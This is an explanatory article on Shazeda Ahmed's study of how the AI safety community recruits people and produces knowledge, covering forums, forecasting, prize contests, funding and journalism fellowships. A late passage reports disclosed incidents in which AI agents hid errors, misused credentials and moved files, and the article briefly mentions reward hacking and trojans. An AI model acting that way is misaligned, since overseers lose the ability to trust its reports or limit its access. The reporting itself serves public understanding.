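# Shazeda Ahmed's study of the AI safety community and how it produces knowledge

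## Who Ahmed is and why she began studying AI safety in 2022

Shazeda Ahmed is a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies the people working on AI safety much as a sociologist of science would study a laboratory. She asks how they find one another, what they accept as evidence and who pays for their work. Her main publication on them, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", was written with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang and appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Field-building means deliberately enlarging a research field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. The paper aims to describe one network of people and how it produces knowledge, not to judge whether advanced AI is dangerous.

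Ahmed studied China before she began studying AI safety. According to the notes of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she completed her doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information in 2022 with a dissertation on how the Chinese state and Chinese companies together built the country's social credit system. She did part of the fieldwork in Beijing as a Fulbright fellow at Peking University's law school. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), followed by a Chancellor's Postdoctoral Fellowship at UCLA's Center on Race and Digital Justice. She is now a postdoctoral scholar at DataX, a UCLA initiative on data and its social effects, according to UCLA DataX's interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*.

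Ahmed's later work resembles her dissertation, for which she checked a popular story about a Chinese system by interviewing the people building it. Many people in the United States believed that every Chinese citizen had a morality score, computed from data that government and technology companies shared freely. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that she found a narrower system of blacklists. Someone who committed an administrative violation and then missed a court date could end up on a list that the authorities shared with airlines, rail operators and technology companies, which restricted what that person could do. Her interviews also revealed considerable friction. City governments worried about overstepping their authority if they punished a blacklisted person twice, and they distrusted company data that they could not verify. Companies designed their own schemes to get ahead of legislation.

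### The ideas that joined one community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good with money and careers. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed traced it to philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge who wanted to apply utilitarianism, the theory that judges actions by the welfare they produce. One of their proposals was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job available and donating a tenth of the income, later more, to effective charities. One of the hosts illustrated the early reasoning with deworming in Kenya, where medication can do more for education than school funding because children with parasites cannot make use of the school.

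Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, applies this kind of reasoning to people who do not exist yet. Much of its force comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people. An action that lowers the chance of losing that future by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), far more than a deworming program could save for a comparable sum. But nobody can measure that reduction in risk, and when the possible population is so large, even a wild guess will produce a large number of expected lives saved.

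An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and now opposes them, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that under the second half of this definition, a humanity that survived but never re-engineered itself or settled space would also count as an existential catastrophe. This is a critic's reading, and Torres added that many employees of AI companies do not share the vision behind it or do not know of it. Still, it explains why two people who both say they want to prevent existential risk can want quite different futures.

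Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. Ahmed told Overthink that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, repeatedly describes AGI as outperforming humans at every economically valuable task. His definition is stricter in that it covers every task, but looser in that it counts only tasks that someone pays for. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Ahmed divides this work into stages in which researchers identify the values, encode them in a system, and then test whether the system follows them in varied circumstances.

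The standard example of why this might go wrong comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. A very capable machine has the single goal of making paperclips. It is not hostile to humans, but it turns every resource it can reach into paperclips, including the resources humans need to live. The example shows that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm, but not how likely such a machine is, which is the subject of much of the later argument about AI safety.

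These ideas build on each other. If the far future matters most, then whatever could destroy it matters most, and if AGI could destroy it, then alignment becomes one of the best things a person can work on. EA turned this reasoning into career advice. Its adherents rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and AI risk ranked high on importance and, because few people then worked on it, on neglectedness.

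AI safety has a longer history than its recent publicity suggests. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, when writers on AI risk began using decision theory and Bayesian probability instead of looser speculation about the future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also starts with Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and gives a major role to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which reframed concerns about AI risk as five technical problems. A computer scientist could work on one of these, reward hacking, without holding any view about the far future. Reward hacking occurs when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

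Ahmed and her co-authors use "AI safety" to mean the network of people connected by a particular set of ideas and institutions. Many people who make AI systems safer do not belong to it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and her co-authors' description of AI safety practitioners as people interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and treats it as an example of a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field. A broader conception would also include accidents, misuse and other harms of any size. Findings about the network may not hold for people outside it, such as an engineer who tests self-driving car software.

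### AI ethics, and an opposition Ahmed rejects

AI ethics is the usual label for research and advocacy on documented, present-day harms of AI. Ahmed's examples on Overthink were a hiring algorithm that learns from the résumés of white men from Ivy League universities, and a face recognition system that leads police to arrest the wrong person. She said people had been working on such problems for years before a community took the name AI safety. A wrongful arrest can be documented after it happens, whereas the case that AGI might cause a catastrophe has to be argued in advance.

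Observers often present the two as rivals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes "often opposing camps" that share some concerns, and a research community that was badly fractured by 2023. It attributes the split partly to competition for money, but also to differences in values and ways of knowing.

Treating AI ethics as the opposite of AI safety "has never made sense to me", Ahmed told Overthink, because people who study the social, labor and political sides of AI do not necessarily regard their work as AI ethics. She does not use the label for herself. If she is right, one side of the supposed opposition is a loose collection of scholars and advocates whom others have grouped under one label. Coverage of the wider debate has moved in the same direction. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices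 rather than two sides.

Ahmed thinks that AI safety receives far too much money and attention compared with everyday harms, and she says so often. But she rejects the idea that there are two teams and that she must choose one. In one conversation, she cited a friend who expects that things could "get really weird really soon" and who does not want to discard everything the community works on, and said she agreed. She also described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest.

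### Epistemic culture, and a question from the 1980s

The term "epistemic culture" in the paper's title comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. It refers to the shared practices a group of researchers uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as known. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr Cetina compared high energy physics and molecular biology by observing scientists at work.

How researchers deal with error is a good example, and it is central to Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*. Particle physicists spend much of their effort studying the noise, drift and blind spots of their own apparatus, because they can trust a signal only when they know what the detector would have recorded without one. When a procedure fails, molecular biologists seldom try to find out why. They change a step, run it again and keep the version that works. Both fields are serious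 empirical sciences, though each would look odd by the other's standards. Every research field has an epistemic culture, so saying that AI safety has one is not a criticism in itself. The useful question is what AI safety researchers accept as a reason to believe something.

That question is harder when the object of study does not yet exist. In *What Is a Laboratory?*, a chapter of the same book, Knorr Cetina (1999) observed that laboratories rarely handle things as they occur in nature and work mostly with images and traces of them. Particles leave tracks in a detector, but the AGI that Ahmed's subjects worried about in 2022 had left no traces, and she told Overthink that her group wanted to know what it means to produce knowledge about something so speculative. A good deal of alignment research, however, consists of experiments on existing models, whose failures anyone can examine. The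 doubtful step there is the inference from those models to later, more powerful ones.

An epistemic community is a group of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge, and its epistemic culture is what they do to produce it. This distinction helps with marginal cases, such as a professor who takes a grant from the community, and even writes in its terms for a while, without sharing its values.

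Ahmed also models her work on that of Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied AI laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s and died in 1997. The people Forsythe studied built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment from rules and facts that the builders collect by interviewing the specialist. Ahmed says Forsythe wanted to know what these people thought they were doing when they did AI.

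Forsythe found that the builders systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it. She connected this with a well-known fault in their programs, which would "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that they failed abruptly on problems slightly outside what they covered. The builders regarded the fault as purely technical. Forsythe argued that it also came from their tacit assumptions about work and knowledge, since people who overlook part of what they do themselves are likely to overlook it in the expert they interview.

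Ahmed told Hendrix that Forsythe's question is "still the most relevant" and that she is constantly trying to answer it. Forsythe's posthumous collection, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, includes a chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence Invents Itself". In May 2025 Ahmed gave a talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, titled "Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself", apparently a deliberate echo.

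### The FTX Future Fund and the start of the project

Ahmed had known people in the AI safety community for years before she studied it. At Berkeley she kept meeting them at academic and industry events, where they were a close-knit group on the margins of the discussion. During fieldwork in China in 2019, she heard about effective altruism from Bay Area acquaintances who wore its merchandise but told her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. She told UCLA DataX that she took up the subject because she saw talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China turn into talk of a race to AGI.

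Ahmed began her study in response to funding from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who in 2022 was a billionaire and a prominent effective altruist. Through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body connected with the exchange's philanthropic arm, he committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes. The grants went to organizations, research, media projects and individuals, and many supported work on AI. Ahmed told Hendrix she expected the money to boost a community that was already close-knit and well placed to have influence.

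She and her Princeton colleagues therefore began with the fund and looked at whom it supported. Some recipients were plainly insiders. Others were computer science professors whose grants freed them from teaching for a semester so they could do research. Ahmed said these professors thought of the money as just another grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. They interested her because they showed the community's boundary opening. Starting from a funder's list turns up people connected to that funder, so this method helps trace the money but is a poor way to estimate how much AI safety work went on elsewhere.

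Early on, Ahmed asked her co-authors why studying the community would have been important if it had dissolved a year later, in 2023. They answered that they would still have learned how an AI hype cycle works, including what beliefs it can lead people to accept without much critique and how people arrange their lives and careers around those beliefs.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved, but other philanthropies and individual technology billionaires kept funding AI safety work. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. Ahmed described the release to Overthink as a marketing stunt, but she also thought it made skeptics at the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned about AI's risks. By May 2024 she was telling Hendrix that the community, far from collapsing, was bigger than ever. She thought the old argument that AI safety deserved support because everyone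 neglected it no longer held, and she wanted to know what the community would do with its power.

These ideas spread faster after Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared, which complicates the project's starting premise that his money was what brought them into public life. Other donors, ChatGPT and the institutions the community had already built must account for much of the growth, though the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

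By then, the Princeton group had divided the work in two. Princeton CITP's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a seminar notice from the time, describes one collaboration on the community's epistemic culture and another on the daily work of people in alignment. The first became the 2024 paper. The second is an interview study whose findings were still preliminary in May 2025, according to the announcement of the Santa Cruz talk, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

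## The 2024 paper: how the community recruits members and produces knowledge

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her four co-authors examine which social, intellectual and organizational practices built the AI safety community and keep it going. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one epistemic community. They also argue that its recruiting and research support each other, because the same forums, contests and organizations often serve both purposes. They support these claims by describing four kinds of activity, which they call "sites": web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

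This is a stronger claim than saying that these people know one another and share funders. It requires evidence that people involved in the forums, forecasting, research and contests accept similar kinds of reasons for believing something.

### What the authors worked from

Ahmed (2023) described the group's method in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, an essay for the academic blog Crooked Timber. ("Epistemic monoculture" is her term for the dominance of one way of producing knowledge about AI.) In spring 2022 the group began reading the founding texts on existential risk and tracing their links to longtermism and effective altruism. To find out what the new field meant by "AI safety", they first identified the research, fellowships, community projects and institutions that funders were supporting, then described what that funding had produced.

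*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography. An ethnographer normally spends a long time watching and talking with the people being studied, as Knorr Cetina did with physicists. Ahmed's essay describes something closer to mapping the community through documents and funding. She attended a talk early on and had known people in the community for years, but the interviews with alignment researchers belong to the group's other study.

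Documents support some of the paper's claims better than others. Job boards, contest rules and reading lists are good evidence of what a community teaches and rewards, and grant lists show which organizations depend on the same donors. These documents don't show what members privately believe, or how many forum readers ever act on what they read. They also can't show what would have happened without the field-building. Someone who took a job in AI safety after reading career advice might have taken it anyway, and the authors had no comparison group to test this.

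### Web forums and career advice

Newcomers often find the community through a book. In Ahmed's example, someone reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wants to discuss it with like-minded people, and finds the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum. She told Overthink that many of the people her research group came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. They tended to read the same few books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. She also counts LessWrong among the effective altruist forums, although it grew out of the rationalist community, a separate group devoted to improving human reasoning. The two communities have overlapping members, and the paper describes this sort of merging.

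The forums produce essays, arguments and a good deal of research, much of it by volunteers. A post gains standing when respected readers praise it, dispute it or build on it. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has written on the military origins of AI, noticed that authors revised their texts in response to comments, somewhat as in peer review. He liked how readable the writing was but thought it lacked the precision that comes from expert vetting, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News.

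The nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives career advice and runs a job board that visitors can browse by effective altruist cause. Ahmed told Overthink that the board's AI listings included jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and in the British government. In her essay she calls such services a pipeline into AI work. The job board is good evidence that this pipeline exists, but only figures on applicants and hires could show how many people enter AI work through it.

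### Forecasting

Forecasters produce dates and probabilities. In the form of forecasting Ahmed describes, an organization hires professionals to predict a specific outcome, such as when a model will reach a given benchmark score, and to defend the prediction. If a model reaches that score sooner than predicted, some in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the people trying to make it safe can manage, and as a reason to fund more safety research.

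The forecast supports only the first step of that inference. A model that beats the forecast is evidence that capabilities are growing faster than informed people expected. The benchmark does not measure how fast safety work is moving, so it cannot show whether that work is falling behind. It also matters whether the same people would accept a result that came later than forecast as a reason to spend less.

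Members of student groups also forecast informally by adjusting their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end badly. Forecasters can build a reputation on benchmark forecasts because these can be scored within months or years. Nobody can score a P(doom) in time for the result to be useful, so its credibility depends on the argument behind it and on who is making it.

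### Research

Ahmed sorts AI safety research into four areas. Some researchers monitor models for abilities that appear unexpectedly as the systems grow. Others work on alignment, and others on robustness against improbable but very destructive events, such as a crash caused by automated trading. The fourth area, "systemic safety", concerns systems in use and includes privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias. In 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter announced a machine learning workshop on the same four topics, so the classification appears to be the community's own. It includes algorithmic bias, a standard concern of AI ethics, which makes it harder to treat AI safety and AI ethics as opposites.

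Much of this work first appears on the forums without formal peer review. Ahmed told Overthink that people feel such urgency that they build on each other's posts very quickly. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that by working this way, researchers escaped the burdens of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Speed is useful when the models under study change every few months, but it also means that a mistaken idea can become a premise for later work before anyone outside the community has examined it.

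Ahmed sees value in some of the results. On Overthink, she gave the example of watermarking, which marks a chatbot's output so that readers can tell a machine wrote it. She was unsure whether anyone had got it to work, and she wondered why a limited technical fix for a company's product needed a story about saving humanity.

### Prize competitions

Prizes attract people who might never read the forums. Entrants submit code or papers for a technical challenge, and winners share prize pools that Ahmed reports can reach $1 million. Nonprofits in the field run some of the contests. Her group also saw organizers increasingly attach them to academic computer science conferences, in an effort to make AI safety a normal part of the discipline. Graduate students can list a prize from such a conference on their résumés regardless of their views about the far future.

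The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter was entirely about prizes. Some were for ordinary technical problems, such as detecting trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model), estimating uncertainty, and finding "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Another, the AI Worldview Prize, offered to pay people for changing the sponsor's mind.

The FTX Future Fund announced this prize in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, said the fund's spending on AI depended on difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough. He thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should be focusing on AI even more. The fund published its probabilities for three claims and offered prize money to people who could persuade it to change them.

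| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize listed |

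The fund also offered $200,000 each for a new standard reference on any of these questions and a standard critique of its position. The smallest award was $15,000.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much persuasion the top prize required. Under the rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18, and 3% corresponds to odds of about 0.03, so arguing the fund down from 15% to 3% meant dividing its odds by about 5.7. Arguing it up to 75%, where the odds are 3, meant multiplying them by 17. By this measure, the thresholds made the $1.5 million easier to win for a skeptic than for someone who thought the fund too relaxed. The same holds for the claim about 2043, where the factor was about 8 for the skeptic and 12 for the other side.

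The judging depended more on the community. The fund asked entrants to publish on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, though they could publish elsewhere and submit a form. It did not plan to read everything and would rely partly on trusted researchers to point out what deserved attention. Beckstead expected a winner to publish an argument, get a lot of positive attention, and then persuade the fund's staff, probably after talking with them.

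Beckstead anticipated the objection that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause might be reluctant to call it a mistake. As a check, the company Good Judgment would select a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The panel would reach its own verdicts on a selection of entries that forum users had upvoted or nominated, so the forums would still partly determine what it read. If the panel favored an entry that the fund had passed over for a large prize, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such payment for each of the three claims. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term events and compared them to a lay jury.

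The rules are also unusually explicit about what counts as a good reason. Beckstead wanted arguments with clearly stated premises and explicit probabilities, and opposing views presented charitably. He said that a group of technical experts who reached a different conclusion could sway the fund, more so if they seemed comfortable thinking in subjective probabilities. The fund's own figures were what it "would consider fair betting odds", not the results of well-confirmed models. A funder deciding how to spend money this year has to act on some estimate, stated or not, while a particle physicist, who would not accept a number on those terms, can wait for data.

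FTX went bankrupt in November, before the December 23 deadline. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, that payment now seemed very unlikely. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then announced its own contest for early 2023 so that entrants' work would not go to waste. The new contest had the same purpose but a smaller prize pool and different judges and criteria, and the foundation stressed that it was not a continuation.

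The introduction to Ahmed's paper discusses the Future Fund's grants but not this prize, and her 2023 essay does not name it either. She puts the largest prize pools at $1 million, less than a single top award in this contest, so she probably had other contests in mind. The prize still fits her account closely because it combined all four sites. Entrants wrote research about forecasts and posted it on the forums to win a prize.

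### From a campus group to a company job

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with a hypothetical computer science student at an American university who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds AI safety forums, and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds large language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student realizes that the community that shaped these decisions also influences how industry, academia, the media and policymakers think about AI.

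The scenario shows how the sites are supposed to reinforce one another. Companies recruit from the forums, and their employees write and read research there. That research informs forecasts, which guide donors. The donors pay for prizes and student groups that bring in new recruits. The link from forecasts to money is the easiest to document. Beckstead wrote that a change in the fund's probabilities would alter how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

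The Anchorage Daily News report describes a real student similar to the hypothetical one. Gabriel Mukobi was a Stanford undergraduate concerned with animal welfare who found it hard to believe that AI could destroy humanity. He joined the university's effective altruism club, and in 2022 he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. He planned to recruit students broadly and "funnel" the most promising ones onward. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the summer of 2023, when he was moving on to a master's degree in computer science.

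Money supported this path at several stages. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the risk of rogue AI. Its fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 annually and gave them another $14,500 to buy health insurance. It also covered their groups' expenses, to a limit of $100,000. Groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. Ahmed told Overthink that someone who went on to work on alignment at Anthropic might make $400,000.

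Mukobi's case partly supports the scenario. He had already heard the idea, and doubted it, before he joined the club. He came to take it seriously afterwards, which fits the paper's account, but by 2022 rapid progress in AI was also making the warnings look more plausible to him. One biography can't separate the effect of field-building from the effect of that progress. The report is also not fully independent evidence, because it quotes Ahmed, who has said that her group's work partly inspired the Post's reporting on campus groups.

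Ahmed notes that a growing number of people enter the field without any attachment to effective altruism or longtermism, but she argues that they must still pass through institutions shaped by those ideas. If so, they may pick up the community's working habits without its values, which fits the idea of an "epistemic culture" better than that of a community defined by shared values. "Must" seems too strong, though. By 2023 a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford was preparing to teach alignment as a regular computer science course, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine there who found the arguments about AI risk persuasive, said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried.

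The law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that anyone can draw the community's boundary precisely. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he treats membership as a matter of shared concerns, somewhat like being a progressive or a conservative, and describes people from many countries and professions. The thesis of Ahmed's paper is most convincing for the core group that reads the same forums and gets money from the same donors, and less so for people who share only its concerns.

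### Influence and criticism

Ahmed and her co-authors say that existential risk from AI became a regular topic in the news in under a year, and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the community for solutions. They attribute this largely to where the community's members work, and argue that because members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organizations, they are sure to keep contributing to the debate. Frazier quotes this argument with approval but adds that the effects remain to be seen. He points out that a public letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had drawn headlines but had done nothing to slow it.

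*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* has a section on public criticism of the community. The authors acknowledge that other groups also worry about AI's effects on society, and that observers often set the community against AI ethics. They chose not to study those other groups in depth. They conclude that the community's influence has persisted despite the criticism. Powerful people may have ignored sound objections, or they may have heard the objections and found them unconvincing. The paper cannot settle which, because it includes no comparable study of the critics or of how officials weighed the two sides.

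The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the journal First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. The editors therefore had a position of their own, and the issue's papers supplied the evidence for it. Metcalf told Hendrix that Ahmed's paper showed "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science", which is blunter than anything in its abstract.

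The editors used an unusual form of peer review. After a conference rejected one of her papers, Burrell asked around for other work on power in AI that had not been accepted anywhere. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. The editors also collected the reviews that the papers had received elsewhere. Metcalf said many of these objected that the work seemed negative about the community or generalized too much about people, which he saw as pressure not to name power.

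He may be right about some of those reviews, but a complaint about overgeneralizing can also be an ordinary methodological objection, and it is relevant to a paper that argues that many groups form a single community. Reviewers who share a journal issue's theme are well placed to sharpen an argument but less likely to reject its premise. Critics of the forums raise much the same concern about research vetted by sympathetic readers.

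Someone other than the authors posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the forums the paper describes. One reader struggled with the text and could not find the "actual main takeaway". The complaint is partly fair because, although the abstract states the thesis, the introduction mostly lists what each part of the paper will do and includes little of what the authors learned from forecasting or prizes. The post drew three comments, none of which discussed whether the paper had described the community correctly.

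## Ahmed's public arguments about policy, the media and China, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 paper describes the AI safety community's influence but makes no recommendations to policymakers about it. Ahmed has made recommendations in interviews, speaking for herself and not for her co-authors. She made her arguments about policymakers' time, biological weapons and short timelines in 2024, and set out her concerns about journalism and the history of the AI race in 2026.

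### Policymakers' limited time

Ahmed told Overthink that any law or executive order takes a lot of work and that policymakers have limited time. Her example was a recent executive order on AI that drew on the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over industry. Safety advocates feared that someone might buy enough computing power to build a weapon. She thought that addressing this fear had taken energy away from rules for AI in everyday life.

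Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety may make policy that changes nothing. Meanwhile, they put off problems that already have proposed solutions a government could test and measure. She added that by delaying, the United States loses the chance to set norms that other countries might follow.

Part of this argument is weak. Ahmed said that if the government made rules against AI-assisted bioweapons and no such weapon ever appeared, the effort would have gone into preventing something that might never have happened anyway, but that is also true of most fire regulations. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that called for less talk of AI doomsday, defends the usual principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Her point about time is stronger,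 because even if the risk is real, a committee that spends an afternoon on AGI can't use that time to discuss hiring algorithms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

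The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint of distraction that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

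A post on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes this result to mean that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is premature for Ahmed's version of the claim, because a legislature has limited hours, even if people can start worrying about one danger without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A direct test would count hearings, bills and staff time for each kind of risk before and after 2023. It could show that everyday harms lost time to AGI, or that AI as a whole gained time at the expense of other subjects.

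The line between speculative and real risks has also moved since 2024. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its own agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, misbehaved. The four newest cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six cases disclosed in September came from training and testing unreleased models, which hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

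It is therefore no longer speculative to say that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes, or that the developers might not notice for months. Human extinction remains speculative, because inferring it from a misused password requires a long argument about what later systems will be able to do. The incidents also suit Ahmed's preference for policies that governments can test, since a legislature could require companies to report such cases within a fixed number of days and then check whether they do.

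### Biological weapons

Ahmed's main example of a misplaced priority was the fear that AI would help someone build a biological weapon. She told Overthink that instructions have been on the internet for as long as it has existed, and that the hard part is getting a laboratory and reagents and making the weapon. She credited this point to her UCLA mentor Safiya Noble and to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

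The best reply is that beginners need more than written instructions. When a laboratory procedure fails, they do not know which step to change. A chatbot that looks at the failed result and suggests what to try next would offer help that a document on the internet does not.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a randomized trial with 153 novices, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence for Ahmed's view, and much better than either side had in 2024. But the trial tested only models from mid-2025, and a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. It also didn't test how much the models would help trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and perhaps a laboratory.

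Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), a report on what the model can do and what risks it poses, supports the opposite view. Anthropic treats this model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers weapons that are not novel, and the higher covers novel ones. Ahmed might answer that a company gains from describing its product as powerful, and she has cited the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's view that warnings about powerful AI add to the hype. But a company that classifies its own model as dangerous also gives governments a reason to restrict it. The classification is a judgment about risk and does not show that any novice has succeeded with the model's help.

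Ahmed was probably right about the models of 2024, and the trial suggests that her point still held for novices a year later. Neither source is enough to judge the models of late 2026. If she is right that materials are the main obstacle, that is also a reason to control the sale of dangerous materials, which is feasible and does not depend on how good the models become.

### Journalism fellowships and the TIME list

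In spring 2026 Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropies pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already hold views shaped by AI safety. She was concerned that they might be "laundering that ideology through major media". She did not name a program, but the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism fits the description.

Tarbell's fellows take a three-month course in AI and journalism and then work as newsroom reporters for nine months, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000. The center's largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

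The arrangement became controversial after a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helps fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the center keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He added that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its factual findings. Coefficient Giving told Tani that it was not involved in coverage decisions, and people familiar with the arrangements at several host newsrooms said that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows.

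By October 2026 Tarbell was describing two firewalls, one between its donors and the center and one between the center and the newsrooms it pays. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. The NBC case shows why disclosure matters, since readers learned of the connection only after the subject of the story complained.

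These rules address the suspicion that a donor might order or kill a story. Ahmed's concern is about the beliefs that reporters bring with them, which a firewall doesn't affect. Those depend on whom Tarbell selects and what it teaches them. The center says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", a rule that the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes. But it has also recruited among effective altruists in their own terms. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a call for applications on their forum, described journalism as a career "neglected by those interested in reducing risks from advanced AI" and said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". In the following year's call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the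 same passage still mentioned policy proposals but not safety standards or neglect.

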